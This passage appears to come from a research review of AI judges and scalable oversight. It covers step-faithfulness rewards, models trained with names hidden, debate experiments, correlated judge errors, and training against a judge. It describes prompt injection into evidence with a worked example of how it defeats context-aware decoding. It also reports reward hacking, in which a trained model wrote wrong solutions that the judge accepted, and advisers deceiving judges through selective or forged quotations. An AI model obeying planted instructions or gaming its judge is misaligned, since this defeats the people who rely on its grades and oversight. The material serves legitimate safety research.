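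They then trained three sizes of Qwen3 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the rewards they earn. One version earned rewards only for the final answer, while the other also earned them for faithful steps, which a separate model scored. The table gives the average faithfulness of the steps, as scored by a Qwen judge.

| Model | Before training | Answer rewarded | Answer and steps rewarded |
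|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

Rewarding only the answer made the smallest model more accurate but less faithful. Adding the step reward improved both accuracy and faithfulness. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, the smallest model's score rose from 17.7 before training to 39.1 with the answer reward and 40.1 with both rewards. The larger models became about one point more faithful than they were before training, so the step reward helped mainly by reversing the loss of faithfulness caused by the answer reward or by improving a weak model.

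Even these gains need some caution, because the trained models may partly have learned to produce what the AI judges rate highly. The Qwen judge that measured the results was also one of the three language models that had supplied the labels used to teach the scoring model what a faithful step looks like. Scores from a second judge, from the Gemma family, showed the same pattern, but a different Gemma model had also supplied labels. Human ratings of a sample would help settle whether the models learned to suit the judges.

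The step reward takes much more computation than an answer reward because a model has to check every step during training, but it could suit judges well. If a grader writes that the answer key is wrong, as GPT-4o did about Mowgli's enemy, a step reward could penalise that sentence directly, even when the final mark is right. Preference training on pairs of responses, which improved reward models' treatment of refusals, doesn't identify where the reasoning departed from the text.

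The method depends on judges that can recognise an unfaithful step, but current judges make mistakes. The best one that Pham and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 81.5 out of 100 on steps that people had labelled. Gemma 4 31B's score rose from 68.8 to 77.5 when its prompt included a list of typical errors, such as attaching a fact to the wrong person.

### A model that never learned the names

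The most drastic approach is to keep facts out of the model. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained models from scratch on text in which a program had replaced names with labels such as PERSON184. A label stays the same throughout a document but has no connection to the same label in another document, so the model can learn how biographies work but not where any particular person was born. Dates and numbers stay in the text. When people use the model, a program replaces the names in their prompt with labels and restores them in the answer.

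For each of these models, the researchers trained a counterpart on the same text with the names left in, then fine-tuned both for each test. The largest model trained without names had 3 billion parameters. On factual questions without any supporting text, its accuracy was 3.8 percent, compared with 40.3 percent for its counterpart. Part of this gap was inevitable, because the questions also had labels instead of names, and a question about where PERSON1 was born can't be answered without supporting text.

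The tests with evidence included two judging tasks, and the model trained without names did better on both. On FEVER claims, its F1 score was 94.9, compared with 87.5 for the matching model trained with names. On HaluBench, where the task is to decide whether an answer goes beyond its source, it was right 75.8 percent of the time, compared with 67.7 percent. Randomly hiding words or shuffling names in the training text brought only slight gains, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from disrupting the text in general.

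In another test, models could search Wikipedia before judging FEVER claims. Hiding names in training reduced the share of unsupported answers from 14.9 to 8.6 percent. When the program supplied search results directly, the model trained with names hidden abstained on 20 percent of claims, compared with 13 percent for the model trained with names visible.

Labels may also make these tasks easier in a way that has little to do with memory, since a label that appears in both the claim and the evidence makes the match obvious. Cohen and colleagues report that the pattern held when they varied how and when they hid the names.

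This method has by far the largest drawbacks of any here, because it requires training a new model and giving up much of what makes large models useful. The experiments used at most 20 billion tokens of text, a tiny amount by current standards. A grader for hard physics questions needs a lot of knowledge to see that two expressions are equal, and nobody knows how well such a model could learn it. The model would also keep beliefs that don't involve names, including any idea of what counts as unsafe.

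### Planted instructions

A document may contain instructions as well as information. Someone who expects a judge to read their essay could add "Mark this answer correct," perhaps in white text that a human reader won't see. This is called prompt injection. Sun and colleagues warn that making models follow supplied text more closely could make them more vulnerable to it, but they didn't test this.

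In principle, a judge can stay confined to the supplied evidence without obeying instructions that appear in it. The evidence determines what the judge may treat as true, while the person who runs the judge decides what it should do. "Mark this answer correct" is not evidence that the answer matches the key, so a well-confined grader would ignore it. But a model may not learn that distinction from training that only rewards it for paying more attention to the text.

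Context-aware decoding doesn't distinguish evidence from instructions, because it strengthens every effect of the text. Suppose a document doesn't support a claim but contains a planted order to accept it, and the order raises the score for "Supported" from −0.3 to 0.9, while the score for "Unsupported" goes from 1.0 to 1.2. "Unsupported" still scores slightly higher, so the attack fails under ordinary decoding. Context-aware decoding with a = 0.5 adjusts the scores to 1.5 for "Supported" and 1.3 for "Unsupported", so the attack succeeds. Repeating the evidence, the easiest way to make a model rely on it, has the same problem if the document contains an order. Sun and colleagues point to security research in which repetition alone strengthened a model's tendency to give a particular response.

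REAL might help a verifier resist orders planted in a document, because it trains the verifier to abstain unless it finds sentences that settle the claim, and an order doesn't settle a claim. But its training documents came from Wikipedia and presumably contained no attacks, so the verifier could also have learned to cite whatever sentence points most clearly to a label, such as a planted "This claim is supported." Requiring the verifier to quote its evidence offers some protection, because a person who sees that sentence cited will recognize the attack at once.

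Researchers could measure the risk by testing the same verifier before and after training. They would add an instruction to some documents and a false factual statement to others, then count how many verdicts each changed. Successful training should make the verifier rely on the false statements more often, because a judge confined to the evidence has to accept them, but it should not make the verifier more likely to follow the instructions. If both counts rose, the training would have taught the verifier to obey text in general.

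Even a judge that ignored every order planted in the evidence could still be misled by false facts there. The more strictly a judge relies on the evidence, the more reliably a forgery will mislead it. Only controlling who can write or edit the evidence protects against this.

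## What confinement does for the oversight of stronger models

When people supervise an advanced AI system, much of the evidence may come from the system itself, as an argument, a log or a selection of quotations. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes several methods of scalable oversight. Some researchers split a hard evaluation into parts that a person can check, and others train a strong model on a weaker one's labels. In a third method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. Debate experiments provide a lot of evidence about what happens when a judge knows less than the systems it judges.

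A judge's own opinion is least useful when the system it supervises knows more than it does. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash judge Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions to abstract reasoning puzzles. Working alone, the stronger model solved 62.5 percent of the puzzles and the judge solved 12.5 percent. If the judge had accepted only solutions that matched its own, it would have rejected at least four-fifths of the correct ones.

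Checking is often easier than solving, so a judge can do better by working through the solution it is given. But *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts in AI solutions to hard science problems, found that judges miss faults when the problem is too hard for them to solve. Their remaining errors are therefore mostly failures to object to flawed solutions.

### A story the judge can't read

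A team led by Geoffrey Irving proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Testing this is hard because researchers need debaters who know more than the judge, but must also know the right answer themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues solved this by hiding a text from the judge, using the judge's lack of information as a substitute for lesser ability. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, while the judge saw only a question about it, with one right answer and one tempting wrong one.

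The debaters and judges were 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. The software highlighted real quotations, so the judge knew they were genuine. On average, a debate revealed only 3.5 percent of the story.

For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, which researchers call consultancy. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with the adviser would be right in 50 percent of cases.

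Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of stories but had language models debate. The table gives the judges' percentage accuracy in both studies.

| Judges | Debaters and advisers | Unaided | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 74 | 84 |
| People (Michael and colleagues) | GPT-4 | – | 80 | 78 |
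| People (Khan and colleagues) | Language models | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Language models (Khan and colleagues) | Language models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Michael and colleagues didn't test unaided judges separately, but in 91 percent of debates the judge initially gave each answer a 45 to 55 percent chance of being right. Debate made no clear difference with GPT-4, which quoted little useful evidence and defended wrong answers badly.

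In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, a program checked each quotation for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked it as verified or unverified. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

The researchers also tried debates with only arguments and debates with only quotations. Model judges did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone, so the debaters' arguments evidently helped the side with the wrong answer more than they helped the judge. This is good evidence for confining a judge to verified material, although the experiment didn't test what happens when that material contradicts the judge's memory.

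### Why researchers test the judge alone

An accuracy of 76 percent means little unless we know how accurate the judge is without help. The unaided judges in the table saw only the question and the two answers. The model judges did about as well as guessing. The human judges did somewhat better, presumably because some answers sound more likely than others.

Khan and colleagues also gave model judges the full story, and those judges scored 92.5 percent. The two baselines give a measure of how much debate helped:

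share of gap closed = (accuracy with debate − unaided accuracy) / (accuracy with full story − unaided accuracy)

For the model judges, this comes to a little over 60 percent.

A judge that remembered the stories would distort these figures. The stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues warned that GPT-4 had probably seen them in training. Suppose a judge remembers the answers to 40 percent of the questions. Of the rest, it gets half right by guessing when it is alone and 76 percent right after a debate. It would score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 percent, alone and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.76, or about 86 percent, after a debate. The 86 percent score would make debate look more effective than it is, but the 16-point gain would make it look less effective, because debate adds 26 points for a judge without those memories.

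The share of the gap closed would stay the same, because memory shrinks both parts of the fraction by the same proportion. But that correction fails if the debate itself makes the judge remember more. A model might not recognise a story from a short question, but then recall the rest of it after reading a word-for-word quotation. The extra accuracy would look like a benefit of debate, and a low unaided score couldn't rule this out.

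To test whether the judge relies on knowledge from outside the debate, researchers could rewrite the story so that the other answer is right, have the debaters argue from the new version, and count how often the judge still picks the old answer.

### When the judge already has an opinion

Hiding the story confines the judge to the evidence it is given, because it has almost nothing else to rely on. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested judges with and without this restriction in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They hid an article from the judge in three tasks and hid nothing in six others, which included mathematics, logic and science questions.

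Debate beat a single adviser in both kinds of task. When the article was hidden, debate also beat the unaided judge, except with the weakest judge model. When nothing was hidden, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better with a debate than alone, and a judge that was the same model as the debaters did worse. In the tasks with an article, every judge did best when it was given the article. Debate is therefore a substitute for evidence the judge can't read, and people should give a judge the evidence directly where they can.

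The results are weaker partly because a judge with its own knowledge has less to gain from the debate and, as Khan and colleagues point out, can ignore it. Kenton and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning made their judges no better and sometimes worse. They suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning displaces better reasoning from the debaters. GPT-4o similarly got worse at grading with absurd answer keys when it reasoned first, because it relied on its own knowledge.

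Elasky and colleagues tested debate with a judge that could see everything. A critic read each proposed solution and could agree or disagree with it. Compared with a single adviser, this improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the objections without checking them. These differences may explain when debate helps such a judge, but the evidence is tentative because it comes from only five pairs.

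A confined judge also has to check claims against the evidence. When a critic says that a program fails on some input, that statement is a claim, and the program and the input are the evidence. Staying confined to the evidence therefore means testing the program on that input, which takes skill, rather than simply accepting the critic's statement.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measured what judges believed before they read a debate. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known science and technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft. About half the human judges started with a false general belief about the subject. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while a single adviser left it at about 50 percent.

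Model judges varied much more. The table shows their percentage accuracy before and after a debate. In the last two columns, the prompt had given the judge a false general belief.

| Judge | Own beliefs, before | Own beliefs, after | False belief, before | False belief, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 79 | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 90 | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 91 | 4 | 20 |

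The judges prompted to hold false beliefs mostly kept them. This may overstate how strongly models resist correction, since a judge may treat such a prompt as an instruction to keep the belief. The debates also had no equivalent of the verified quotations, so a sceptical judge had little reason to trust either side.

Judges' opinions can affect their verdicts even when they know none of the facts. Michael and colleagues read the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict and found that in 29 percent of them the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. These judges had never read the stories, but they had expectations about how people behave and how stories go. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged claims about the disease. Debate made both groups more accurate than a single adviser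 did, but it helped those with mainstream views more.

### Mistakes that judges share

A judge that relies on memory is most dangerous when it has the same false beliefs as the model it supervises. Suppose each is wrong on 10 percent of questions. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 1 percent of questions. If half of their mistakes coincide, both will be wrong on 5 percent. The judge is equally accurate in either case, but in the second it could approve up to five times as many errors.

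Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the researchers subtract the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80 percent of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the questions and both would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 1 percent, so they would agree on about 65 percent. If they agree on 80 percent instead, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. Models with independent mistakes score 0. The full version, called CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that slightly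 favor different answers don't count as disagreeing completely.

Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key, using questions drawn from a pool of 8,707. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that could arise because better models are both more accurate and more similar to a capable judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 percent and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51 percent.

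In a study of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. These models are now old, and the study shows a correlation without establishing its cause. An obvious possible cause is that the models were trained on much the same text. If the trend has continued, judges that rely on memory now catch fewer of other models' errors than their accuracy suggests.

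Adding more judges helps only a little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries made up of copies of one Qwen3 model. By a standard formula, n votes with an average correlation of ρ carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, so nine votes with ρ at 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent either.

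*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a similar result for a cheaper, specialised judge. In 82 of 83 cases where that judge was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three strong language models was the same wrong answer. The human raters' unwritten conventions may explain some of these cases.

Evidence can help a judge reject a mistake it would otherwise share. If a grader and the model it is marking believe the same false date, the grader can still reject the answer by following a key that has the right date. A grader that overrides the key with its own belief loses this protection when it shares the model's mistake. Confinement doesn't make all errors independent, though, because similar models may also misread the same sentence in the same way. Goel and colleagues could test how much the evidence helps by giving their judges the answer key and measuring the effect of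 similarity again.

### Training a model towards the judge's beliefs

A judge that supplies the reward for training can pass its beliefs on to the model being trained. Occasionally overriding a document with its own belief only slows the model's learning, as occasional false answer keys do. But if the judge overrides a document in most of its verdicts, the model gets the most reward by giving the judge's answer instead of the document's.

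This is a problem for oversight because the stronger model may have read the document correctly. Training would then teach it to report the weaker model's opinion instead, and the rising reward would look like progress.

Goel and colleagues give some evidence that a supervisor's knowledge passes to its student. In 180 training runs, they trained larger models (the students) on labels from smaller ones (the supervisors) and compared them with the same large models trained on true labels. On test questions that the supervisor got right and the model trained on true labels got wrong, the students were right 42 percent of the time, so they had learned something from their supervisors. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the model trained on true labels got right, the students were wrong 28 percent of the time, and some of those errors probably came from the supervisor too. Students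 gained most when their mistakes had differed most from the supervisor's.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a judge that had no answer key. The reward was the share of eight votes in the model's favour. This reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept.

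The researchers then added a critic, which earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. A program that compared answers with the key achieved 77.3 percent. The critics needed a strict word limit because without one they won almost every time by writing at length.

This shows that a model can learn to exploit its judge's errors, but it doesn't show that the model adopts the judge's beliefs. The researchers may already have the data to test this, because they had the judge model attempt the same problems, and it solved about two-thirds of them. They could check whether the trained model's new mistakes match the judge's wrong answers more often than its mistakes before training did.

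Yue and Vance's experiment on former capitals came closer, because a judge's mistaken rejections taught a model to refuse a whole category of questions. Wrongly withholding a reward can do real damage if the model has something else to say that earns a higher one. This qualifies Elasky and colleagues' view that wrongly accepted answers are worse than wrongly rejected ones because a wrong rejection only withholds a reward. But the judge that caused the refusals had no answer key to override. None of these experiments gave a judge evidence that it disagreed with, used its overrides as the reward, and then tested what the trained model said.

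### Whoever chooses the evidence

A strictly confined judge can be misled by whoever selects its evidence. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human advisers who had to defend a wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. They couldn't alter the story, but they could choose which parts to quote. In 52 percent of the wrong verdicts with a single adviser, the adviser was dishonest and the judge had failed to get the key evidence from them. The corresponding figure in the study by Khan and colleagues was 74 percent.

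This matters outside the laboratory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser. Such a model normally argues for what it takes to be true, so Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study also tested advisers that defended their own preferred answer. On the tasks without images, the advisers chose correctly 84 to 88 percent of the time. The judges were about as convinced when the advisers chose wrongly as when they chose correctly, so they provided little protection against an adviser's honest mistake.

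Stronger systems could make this worse. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive, but more accurate as two debaters did, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found only a small effect of this kind with debaters. An opponent also has to find the missing passage, and in 67 percent of the wrong debate verdicts Khan and colleagues examined, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly.

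Fabrication is a harder problem than omission. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which its answer is right, and the judge couldn't detect it. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people supervising very capable systems will usually have a way to verify quotations. When nobody can trace a document to its source, the judge's own knowledge may be the only check left. That knowledge is limited to what the model learned in training, and it is better used to flag possible fabrication than to decide the verdict.

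Confinement has another drawback when the supervised system is stronger. Khan and colleagues point out that such a system may contain information that no source states in a form it can easily cite. A confined judge would have to abstain on claims based on that information, even when they are true. Depending on the task, this could exclude some of the stronger system's most valuable answers.

### A checker with no opinion

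The proof checker Lean is a completely confined judge. A user gives it a theorem and a proof in a formal language, and its core checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from definitions and theorems it has already checked. Lean can also list any extra axioms the proof relies on. The result doesn't depend on whether the theorem seems plausible or on how capable the author of the proof is.

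A valid proof also stays valid whatever further facts emerge, whereas the next page of a story can reverse the meaning of a quotation. Lean can therefore safely check a proof without any other information, but a judge that sees only selected quotations can be misled by what was left out.

Few tasks allow this, because someone has to write the claim and everything it depends on in a formal language, and nobody can do that for most questions about history, medicine or the conduct of an AI agent. Even in mathematics, a person or model still has to decide whether the formal theorem matches the original question, and the judge in *ProofPatch* was wrong about that in roughly one case in six.

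A solution may also miss the purpose of a task even if every step is correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* describes solutions that reach a number by repeatedly halving an interval, which avoids the analysis that the problem was supposed to test.

Ordinary judges can still use programs for parts of the work, such as running code or doing arithmetic. Khan and colleagues suggest that debates about mathematics may need simulators and that debates about physics could draw on experimental data.

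### An experiment on confinement itself

The debate experiments vary the help a judge gets, but not how strictly it keeps to the evidence. A direct test would compare three versions of one judge: the ordinary model, the same model instructed to weigh the evidence against what it knows, and a version trained on examples with evidence removed or replaced until it reliably follows what it is given. The questions should concern real subjects, because judges have few beliefs about stories they haven't seen before. Researchers would record each version's belief about every question beforehand, as Carro and colleagues did.

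Each version would then judge the questions alone, with a single adviser, after a debate, and with the full document. A fifth condition should have two advisers who never see each other's arguments. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes this comparison, which separates the benefit of the advisers' exchange from the benefit of having a second adviser. In some trials the advisers would leave out the decisive passage, and in others they would cite a forged one.

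To confirm that the trained judge is confined, some documents should also have a changed fact that makes the other answer right. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) warns, based on judges of images, that a judge that keeps its verdict after such a change may have failed to notice it. Researchers should therefore ask the judge separately what the altered passage says, and leave out the cases where it can't tell them.

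If confinement improves oversight, the confined judge should gain most on questions where its original belief was wrong and lose little where it was right. Its advantage over unconfined judges should grow as the debaters become more capable than the judge. If forged and selective evidence leads the confined judge into more errors than unconfined judges make by overriding the evidence, confinement would be a mistake unless somebody else controlled the evidence. Which judge makes more errors depends on how common each kind of case is, so researchers should report results for each kind separately and let users weight them by the mix they expect.

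They could then use each judge to train a stronger model and compare the results with true answers that no judge had seen. That would show whether the benefit remains when training rewards a model for exploiting the judge, and whether the mistakes the model picks up match those the judge was already making.
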